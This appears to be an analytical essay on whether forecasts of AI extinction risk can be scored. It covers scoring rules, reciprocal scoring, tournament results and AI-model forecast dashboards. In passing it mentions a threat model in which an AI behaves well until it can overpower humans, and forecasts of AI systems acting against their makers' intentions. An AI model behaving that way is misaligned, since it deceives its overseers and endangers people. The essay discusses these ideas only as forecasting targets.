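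*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes a hypothetical case in which forecaster A puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. Even if A has the better record, A might be slightly better at forecasting everyday events and still exaggerate one-in-a-million risks ten-thousandfold, because, according to the paper, no scoring rule "adequately penalizes this type of miscalibration".

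### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

Their evidence is a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each answer their own set of questions. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is therefore the better forecaster by construction. How many questions must each answer before there is a 95% chance that F has the better average score?

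Narayanan and Kapoor put the number of forecasts needed for such a test at around a hundred million for the logarithmic score and a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that when a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks (very improbable events with very large consequences), the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

A footnote outlines the calculation. If a question's true probability is 0.5%, F says 0.5% and G says 1%. Usually the event doesn't happen, and F's logarithmic score is better by 0.005. One time in 200 it does happen, and F's score is worse by 0.69. On average, F gains about 0.0015. Averaged over all true probabilities from 0 to 1%, F's gain is about a quarter of G's 1% floor, or 0.0025. With the Brier score, it is a third of the square of the floor, or about 0.00003. F and G give identical answers to the other 99% of questions, so their average gains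 over the whole set are a hundred times smaller, at 0.000025 for the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 for the Brier score.

F's gain must be large enough to distinguish from luck. Narayanan and Kapoor take the variance of a single score to be about 0.1, so the average of N scores typically differs from its expected value by √(0.1/N). The number of questions needed is therefore proportional to the inverse square of F's average gain over the whole set. If the floor is ε, that gain is proportional to ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score, so the number of questions needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ respectively. When ε is 0.01, 1/ε⁴ is a hundred million and 1/ε⁶ is a trillion.

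They ignore the constants, which is reasonable for a rough estimate. Including them raises the figures to about two billion and two trillion, so on its own assumptions the argument is stronger than they claim.

That result depends almost entirely on one of those assumptions, that F and G answer different questions. Almost all the luck comes from the 99% of questions on which they would have agreed. F's set might happen to contain more toss-ups or upsets, and a few of those would outweigh a gain of 0.000025. But forecasting tournaments usually ask everyone the same questions, in which case F and G get identical scores on those 99% and the luck cancels.

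Only the questions below 1% then matter. On these, the gap between the two logarithmic scores averages about 0.0025, and its variance is also about 0.0025. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average gap must be 1.645 times its typical error, which gives:

N = 1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

An exact calculation gives about 1,400. The standard approximation is inaccurate here because the gap consists of many tiny gains and a few large losses. In a mixed set where only one question in a hundred is this improbable, the total is a hundred times larger.

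| How F and G are compared | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, constants ignored | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different questions, constants included | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions, with true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

Asking forecasters the same questions instead of different ones reduces the number of questions needed by a factor of about 20,000 for the logarithmic score and more than 20 million for the Brier score. Eleven hundred questions is still nearly three times the 380 in the tournaments that Friedman and colleagues studied, and few of those were about events this improbable. But an organiser could write 1,100 questions about such events.

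G's error is also small. The error of forecaster A, who says 1% when the truth is one in a million, is far easier to detect. Suppose A gives a 1% chance to each of 299 independent events and none of them happens. If A were right, the chance of that would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so we can reject A's 1% by the usual statistical standard. A forecaster who says 10% fails the same test after only 29 events if none of them happens.

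Dividing three by a stated probability gives the approximate number of events, none of which happens, needed to reject it. Rejecting 0.1% takes about 3,000 such events, and rejecting B's one in a million takes about three million. If none of 299 events happened, that would count against A's 1% without showing that B is right, since somebody who says one in ten thousand would expect the same record. If one of the 299 did happen, it would count heavily against B, who had put the chance of any of them happening at about 0.03%. On the logarithmic score, B would lose 13.8 on that question and A would lose 4.6.

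Narayanan and Kapoor allow that readers can "quibble with the assumptions", but their conclusion changes if every forecaster answers the same questions. As they say, a total score hides exaggeration of rare events, though an organiser can detect it by scoring those events separately.

### Questions that resemble a catastrophe

This reworking doesn't answer their other objection. A forecaster could pass the test on 1,100 questions about floods, coups and bank failures, and a sceptic could still doubt that the result was relevant to AI. Answering that doubt would take a set of questions about events that resemble an AI catastrophe, and nobody has one.

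The nearest thing to such a record dates from September 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast disasters. The institute asks the models about harms of increasing severity, over periods from the next six months to 2100, and publishes the median forecast. Illness and economic damage count as well as deaths, with $220 billion of damage treated as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. The most severe outcome is a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. The median chance of AI causing one was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

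The Forecasting Research Institute also asks people about lesser harms. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that covered a smaller disaster caused by AI and financial losses from cybercrime.

The standard way to check a forecast is to set a deadline and wait, which Harford drily calls "not wholly satisfactory" for the death of all humans. He thinks smaller losses, which we can observe, may tell us something about the larger risks. They would if large AI disasters were scaled-up versions of small ones, as large asteroid impacts are. A forecaster who was right about how often AI causes a billion dollars of damage would then be better placed to estimate how often it causes a trillion. But many people who worry about extinction expect a capable AI to behave well until it can overpower humans. On that view, small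 disasters have other causes, and a decade without them would not be reassuring about extinction.

The forecasts also provide fewer separate tests than their number suggests. A disaster that kills a million people also meets the threshold for a thousand, and one year without a disaster resolves the questions for every severity at once. The institute notes that AI models can forecast many outcomes without getting tired, but that adds forecasts without adding separate tests. Rejecting the dashboard's 0.01% for the coming year as too high would take about 30,000 independent years without a catastrophe.

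The 299 events in the test against A also have to be independent, and outcomes in AI may not be. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that the best forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. Some experts answer that AI's abilities advance together, so the misses from 2022 to 2026 might be one big mistake. Disasters could be linked in the same way. If 299 possible disasters all depend on one ability appearing, so that either all happen or none do, a forecaster who correctly gives each a 1% chance has a 99% chance of seeing none. A clean record would then be very weak evidence. If the 299 fall into ten such groups, the chance of a clean record is still about 90%.

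Alexander also describes a way to get around the shortage of outcomes. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, so they see the whole range of outcomes, whereas history would show only one. They want to find out how well AI models predict the effects of a decision, but the same procedure could supply the true probability that the thought experiment takes for granted. If a civilisation collapses in 3 of 10,000 replays, a forecaster who said 1% was wrong by a factor of about thirty. This would test whether someone can judge small probabilities, but the resemblance problem would remain, because the skill might not carry over outside the game.

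### What survival shows

Each year without a catastrophe provides a little evidence about the estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 0.1%. The first therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99.9%, so if humanity survives the decade, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 1.11 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two equally should then be about 53% confident in the lower estimate, up from 50%.

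Survival is much stronger evidence against a high estimate of extinction than against a low one. If one forecaster gives extinction within ten years a 90% chance and another gives it 10%, survival is nine times as likely under the second estimate. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally at the start should therefore, after ten years without extinction, put a 90% probability on the second estimate being the right one.

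| Forecasts of extinction within ten years | What ten years of survival show |
|---|---|
| 0.1% against 10% | 1.11 to 1 for the 0.1% |
| 10% against 90% | 9 to 1 for the 10% |
| 0.1% against 90% | 10 to 1 for the 0.1% |

Survival can discredit people who are nearly certain of catastrophe soon, but it can't settle the disagreement between Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1%. If both repeated their figures every decade, it would take about 29 decades of survival to reach odds of 20 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. The 9 to 1 odds also require a deadline, which Yudkowsky's 99.5% lacks, although each decade of survival makes that figure harder to reconcile with the view that the danger is close. Survival to 2036 would do little to discredit a forecaster who puts most of the risk after 2050.

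Some people doubt that survival is evidence at all, since nobody could observe anything else. The philosopher John Leslie replies with the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death either, but he would be foolish not to wonder whether they had meant to miss. Similarly, the forecasters stated their probabilities of catastrophe in advance, and survival was more likely under the lower one, so it is some evidence for that estimate over the higher one.

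Extinction leaves nobody to do the scoring, so forecasts of it can be scored only if humanity survives, and then the lower of two probabilities always gets the better score. If a thousand planets each had a real 10% chance of destruction this decade, about a hundred would be destroyed. On each of the others, a historian scoring the old forecasts would give a Brier score of 0.000001 to the person who said 0.1% and 0.01 to the person who said 10%. Lower Brier scores are better, so every historian would conclude that the first forecaster did better, although the true probability was 10%.

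### Whether scoring rules push estimates upward

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring raises the figures. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero that proves wrong, and no run of good forecasts can make up for it. They say Metaculus chose the rule for this reason. Overestimating a rare risk worsens the score very little, as F and G show. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that a forecaster who has only a range should "go with the higher end" of it.

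The Brier and logarithmic scores give forecasters the best expected result when they report their overall probability of an event, averaged over their uncertainty about the true risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The best probability to report is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, which is 1.09%. This is about eleven times the forecaster's median estimate of 0.1% and about a ninth of the highest estimate, 10%.

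Reporting 10%, the top of the range, raises the forecaster's expected loss on the logarithmic score by 0.069 compared with reporting 1.09%. Reporting 0.1%, the bottom of the range, raises it by 0.016. On the Brier score, the increase is 81 times as large at the top as at the bottom. A forecaster who had to choose one end should choose the low one.

Another of their footnotes makes a weaker claim, which is correct. They accept that the rules lead a forecaster to report the mean of a range of beliefs, and suggest that what people ordinarily mean by a "true belief" may be closer to the median. The two can be far apart when most of the risk comes from an unlikely but frightening possibility, as many people think it does with AI. An official calculating expected deaths needs the mean, because a 10% chance of a 10% risk is a 1% risk. But the mean of 1.09% is misleading for someone who wants to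 know how dangerous the forecaster thinks AI most probably is. A forecaster could avoid the problem by giving both possibilities and their weights.

Scoring rules reward honesty because they penalize underestimates when the event happens and overestimates when it doesn't. After extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecast, so only overestimates can be penalized. A forecaster who cared only about the score should therefore announce 0%, whatever they believed. For extinction, then, the incentive is the opposite of the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their argument works better for catastrophes that leave survivors, such as the death of a tenth of humanity.

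They concede that forecasters may not respond to any of this, since nobody will score long-range forecasts soon.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, says that forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because forecasters wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. It recommends also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements, which doesn't depend on the outcome.

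The main method of this kind is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues describe in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021). The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median, so forecasts can be scored without waiting for the event.

It isn't obvious why rewarding forecasters for matching one another's answers should produce good forecasts. Karger and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three answers match. They can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They could settle on any of these numbers, because once they have, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob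 and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and everyone expects people who do it to reach the same answer, Bob and Charlie can match her only by doing it too.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the result as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it. If each team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to choose.

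*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes reciprocal scoring as "output agreement", in which people earn money for giving the same answer, applied to groups. Karger and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that output agreement brings out what participants know in common. Someone who knows more than the others, such as a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few people know, has a reason to leave that knowledge out of the forecast. Their remedy is large teams that share information freely. If each of fifty people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%. That might not work for AI, where an employee may have seen a company's unreleased model and be forbidden to discuss it, because none of the fifty would have a 10% chance of seeing the model.

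Karger and colleagues tested the method twice. In June 2021 they asked members of the public to forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained, randomly divided into three groups. One group could win $100 for the best Brier scores, another for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third knew the organisers would draw the winners at random.

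On the main measure of accuracy, the group paid for the truth and the group paid for matching the panel did about equally well, with median scores of −0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better. The group with no incentive scored −0.34, and the superforecasters scored −0.87. On another measure, which also accounted for how people spread their uncertainty, the group paid for matching did slightly worse than the group paid for the truth, a statistically significant difference. The two groups spent about the same time on the survey and consulted about as many sources.

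This is good evidence that ordinary people try as hard to predict experts' forecasts as to predict events. It is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for an accuracy prize, so the people trying to match them were matching forecasters who had a reason to be accurate. When two groups forecast extinction and each tries to match the other, neither is rewarded for accuracy.

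For the other test, in the summer of 2020, the researchers recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid that year under each of thirteen policies, such as a national mask mandate or a ban on large gatherings, and the researchers paid them for matching the other team's median. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000.

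Narayanan and Kapoor say that in settings such as the Covid study the method did as well as traditional scoring, but that comparison comes from the 2021 experiment. The Covid study had no traditionally scored group, and nobody could observe how many people would have died under policies the government never adopted. Karger and colleagues instead compared the forecasters' rankings with later research. That research also found that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but it mostly found weaker effects for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single measure. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones.

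The forecasters also estimated total deaths if policy didn't change, which gives a rough check. They expected 280,000 in 2020, and the country reported almost 379,000. They expected about 110,000 in 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Few people predicted that year well, and policy did change. Still, two teams can agree closely about which measures work while both are badly wrong about the epidemic.

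Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters answered an anonymous survey about whether they had reported what they believed. Twelve said they always had. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and that the difference averaged about 15%. A difference that size would matter little for a mortality estimate and even less for a P(doom) of 3%. The survey doesn't show what people would report if they disagreed much more strongly with the other side.

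Narayanan and Kapoor think reciprocal scoring avoids the long wait but not the other two problems they raise, the lack of similar cases and the difficulty of scoring tail risks. The Covid study's payment rule illustrates the problem with tail risks. It reduced payment in proportion to the squared distance from the other team's median. If an organiser applied that rule to probabilities, a forecaster who said 1% when the other team said 0.01% would lose almost nothing, because the squared distance is only about 0.0001. A hundredfold disagreement about extinction would reduce the payment less than saying 52% instead of 50% about an election. An organiser could fix this by measuring distance in ratios.

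The problem they raise about anchors is harder to fix. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict one another. With AI extinction, they doubt that more effort turns up much evidence, and forecasters now have an easier way because the 2022 tournament, which rewarded people for predicting one another, published its medians. Anyone who enters another such tournament can look up the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, adjust them slightly for recent news and expect the other side to do the same. The published numbers serve the same purpose as the quick search in Anna's case, and everybody knows that everybody has seen them.

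Anna's case is also the best answer to the objection. If enough people are known to ignore the old medians and work out new estimates, the others will do better by following those people. But this works only if the new estimates are similar, and after four months of argument in the 2022 tournament, the groups' medians differed by a factor of eight.

There is little sign yet that the old estimates have influenced later ones. In the mid-2026 survey, experts gave a 5% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, whereas AI experts in the tournament had given 12%. The survey's respondents were different people, though, and may have had no reason to match the earlier figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's four AI models produced an estimate of 12.3%, almost exactly the tournament experts' figure. That could be a coincidence, since the superforecasters' 2.13% was just as easy to find,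 but the models' training text probably included the tournament's results. If a second tournament produced a much narrower range than the first, that might be because the evidence had improved or because the forecasters had read the earlier report.

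## Whether accuracy on short-term questions lends weight to estimates of extinction

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result, so people often decide whose estimate to trust by looking at how forecasters did on other questions, such as elections or AI test scores. Carissa Véliz seems to reason this way when she says in The Irish Times that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

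Accuracy on short-term questions lends weight to an estimate of extinction only if the score reflects skill more than luck and the skill applies to a question unlike any the forecaster has answered before. Skilled forecasters also have to agree, at least roughly. If people with equally good records give estimates of 0.4% and 25%, a listener can't use those records to decide which to believe.

### The tournament's first 38 results

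The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a direct test, because its 169 participants forecast both ordinary events over the next few years and catastrophes by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in a September 2025 report, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

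Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate participating groups was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So the tournament could detect forecasting skill, but both the group with low estimates of extinction and the group with high ones had it.

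The groups had equal overall scores but made different mistakes. Of the four questions about AI, three were about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, and one was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
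|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

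In both fields, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did. That instinct helped their accuracy on hydrogen and hurt it on AI. Extinction would be about the largest possible change, so trusting the superforecasters' low figure means relying on the same instinct again.

The AI results probably give a listener only modest reason to trust the experts over the superforecasters. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column shows that the experts' forecasts made the actual results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did, which would be strong evidence if the four questions were separate tests. But language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that probably explains all four results. If so, the questions amount to little more than one, on which the ratio is between 2 and 4 to 1.

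The ratio also favours the experts' view of AI progress, but that is only part of the dispute about extinction. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different group of experts how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. The median answer was 5% with no condition on AI progress, 2% if progress was slow up to 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. Learning that progress would be rapid should therefore roughly double a typical expert's estimate. Doubling the 2022 superforecasters' 2.13% for the same event gives about 4%, still well below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave.

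### Two rules that did as well as the forecasters

The organisers also compared the participants with two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median of everyone's forecasts did about one standard deviation better, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

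According to the institute, the rules did well partly because many questions were about improbable events that then didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Both rules put the probability of extinction at zero, because humanity has never died out and there is no trend to extend. A person who followed them would be right about extinction every year until it happened. Some of the accuracy in any short record comes from saying "probably not" about things that usually don't happen, and readers can't tell good judgement from that habit in a record that contains no catastrophe.

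### A correlation close to zero

The institute then checked whether people who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations, which measure how closely two quantities move together on a scale from −1 to 1, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-term accuracy offers "limited evidence" so far about whose long-term estimates are most credible.

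This result is too weak to show that forecasting skill is useless for judging extinction. With 169 participants, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance. Luck in the scores also makes any true correlation look smaller. If half of the variation in people's scores reflects skill, a true correlation of 0.21 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.15. If a quarter does, a true correlation of 0.30 would also appear as 0.15. A moderate relationship could therefore exist undetected.

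The correlation between short-term accuracy and extinction estimates can't settle the question, because it shows whether better forecasters give higher or lower estimates, not whether they are right. Suppose the true risk were 2% and skill carried over perfectly, so that the best forecasters all said 2% while the worst scattered evenly on either side. The correlation would be zero, and skill would show up instead as closer agreement among the good forecasters. A strong correlation could also mislead, since it might show only that people who expect little change do well on questions where little changes.

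The questions were few and unusual. They were the ones that resolved soonest, and none was about whether an AI would turn against people or whether anybody could stop it.

### What 2030 could add

The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he has, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't. Other questions cover how many adults in rich countries are in the workforce and how much of American output comes from software. The answers may show whether AI is changing the economy as well as passing tests.

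Some of the 2030 questions will reveal little about which group forecasts better. Both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, so the result can't favor either. Their median estimates that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030 were 0.01% and 0.35%, so a decade without such a disaster would do little to separate them.

The institute also hopes to learn whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about the long run. Less evidence exists for longer horizons. Astral Codex Ten calls one study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot". In that 2023 study, Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster over time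 on topics where experts had no short-run advantage.

This gives some support for using a person's short-term record to judge their longer-term forecasts on the same subject. Someone who forecasts nuclear proliferation well at five years may still have an edge at twenty-five. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, and forecasters could study how they did it, whereas there are no past cases of human extinction to study.

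### How the expert panel has fared on AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others every month. In a wave that closed in December 2025, it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Because the question counts the best result, the median forecast for 2030 was met years early.

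A reader of the institute's post cautioned that the score came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems in total, since two solved the same one. With so few problems, one lucky solution adds nearly seven percentage points. The objection weakens the claim about how fast AI improved, but it doesn't make the forecast accurate.

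Forecasts about AI in mathematics have followed the same pattern. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Each problem carries a million-dollar prize. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year, and counts this among their failures. In September OpenAI announced a result on one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

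These misses may all come from one big mistake about the speed of AI, but Scott Alexander has also heard another explanation. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened and adjust a little. That method may work badly for AI, and people may do better if they reason from a big idea such as the scaling laws, which describe how AI improves as developers use more computing power.

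If the misses were one piece of bad luck, the superforecasters' other estimates should be as reliable as ever. If their method is at fault, their low estimates of extinction are suspect too, because those estimates started from the world's usual slow pace of change. The results so far fit both explanations.

The panel has other forecasts that nobody can score yet. In June 2026 its median expert gave a 25% chance that a major government would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

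### Remembered remarks and scored probabilities

People arguing about whether to trust a particular speaker usually bring up old remarks. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton's. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of scans. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

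Critics cite this forecast as a reason to discount his 10–20% estimate, but they can't score it. If "completely obvious" meant 99%, the error gives a Brier score of 0.98. If it was a loose way of saying 80%, the score is 0.64. It is also unclear whether he was predicting that software would read scans better than a doctor or that hospitals could manage without the doctor.

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, made a fuller case against Yudkowsky on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, arguing that many people deferred too much to his views about AI risk. Garfinkel noted that in 1999 Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 at the latest and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

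These mistakes are much closer to the subject of P(doom) than Hinton's was. But Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, and he later gave up the plan of racing to build such an AI. A list of someone's worst forecasts also can't show how often that person is wrong. If someone makes hundreds of claims over 25 years, critics can find half a dozen bad ones whether 3% or 30% of them are wrong.

Yudkowsky has at least one numerical forecast on record, and it did well. In February 2022 Paul Christiano wrote up their disagreement about whether an AI could win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%. A few months later the tournament's superforecasters gave a similar question 2.3%, about a seventh of Yudkowsky's figure. One success is a very short record, and even Yudkowsky thought the event improbable. But he stated the probability in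 advance and anyone could check the result, so critics who count his nanotechnology prediction against him should count this forecast in his favour.

Yann LeCun's very low estimate should be judged the same way. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. A critic could cite this to argue that LeCun underestimates AI, just as others cite Hinton's prediction about radiologists to argue that he overestimates it. LeCun could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, and whether chatbots understand is as hard to settle as what Hinton meant.

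Hinton and LeCun both succeeded by continuing to work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, through years when most of their colleagues thought it was a dead end. If that success lends weight to Hinton's estimate of 20%, it lends just as much to LeCun's 0.01%.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland went further than most by grading their own predictions. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. He and Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI begins to automate AI research in 2027 and sets off an arms race between the United States and China. Early in 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened. They estimated that progress on the quantities they could measure had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and they judged most of the other predictions to be on track. At that pace,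 events that take 24 months in the scenario would take about 37.

Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore erred in the opposite direction from the superforecasters. Publishing the comparison was much more accountable than making a remark in an interview, but it gives a pace of progress rather than a forecasting score. The scenario follows one path in detail without giving each step a probability, and its own writers decided how to grade it. The predictions they graded are also about what AI can do, whereas the 70% depends mostly on what AI would do to people.

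### Good records on both sides

Few people who give a high figure have a long scored record, but some do. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with such a record, gave a 25% chance in September 2022 of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came first. Superforecasters in the tournament, which was running at the time, gave a 2.13% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by the same date. A takeover could leave most people alive, so the two figures don't strictly contradict each other. The Irish Times reports that in 2023 nine "expert forecasters" gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. Different definitions can't easily explain the gap between that estimate and the superforecasters', though the extra century could explain some of it.

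Someone who decides to trust the best forecasters therefore still has to choose among them, and could easily choose the ones whose answers already seemed plausible.

Good forecasters don't necessarily use their usual methods on questions about existential risk. Samotsvety (2024) estimated the probability of several events that might lead to an existential catastrophe. For an unintentional biological or chemical disaster, three members gave 10%, 2% and 0.8%. The team combined these into 2.6% using a geometric mean, which gives a single high answer less weight than an ordinary average does. One comment beside the figures reads "Vibes". The members' forecasting records may well make their intuitions better than other people's, but nobody has tested those intuitions on events of this kind, and the highest estimate was more than twelve times the lowest.

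### Forecasts by AI models

AI models now have scored records too. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 one matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test of forecasting ability. The institute offers this as a reason to trust the catastrophe forecasts on its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO).

When the dashboard launched in September, its four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web every week and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The table compares the models' probabilities at launch with the expert panel's answers to similar questions a few months earlier.

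| Event | AIRO's four models | Median expert on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Anything kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Anything kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' forecasts are more pessimistic than the experts' and differ from one another. Opus 5's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5%. The median may already have changed too. Harford put it at less than 5% in a column published twelve days after the launch.

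The forecasting record behind these figures has little to do with extinction, and skill at predicting next month's commodity prices is weak evidence for a forecast about 2100. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others automatically from databases of information such as economic statistics and share prices. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, mostly the database questions and those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has an interest in making this point, but the point is fair.

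AIRO also asks the models how the risk would change if AI improved faster than they expect over the next six months. Their estimate for 2030 rises by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Answers to "if" questions could be very useful to a government, but the models may be bad at them. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. The institute's researchers also told Alexander that when a model is asked to reason like a person who expects very rapid progress, it raises all its estimates about AI without really working out what follows.

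### Whether smaller disasters could supply a reference class

AIRO's forecasts of smaller events may prove more valuable than its forecasts of large ones. It covers human-caused epidemics, cyberattacks, and incidents in which an AI acts against its makers' intentions. Some of these forecasts can be checked within a few years, so forecasters can build a record on them. If small AI disasters happen often enough to be counted, they might also provide the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing.

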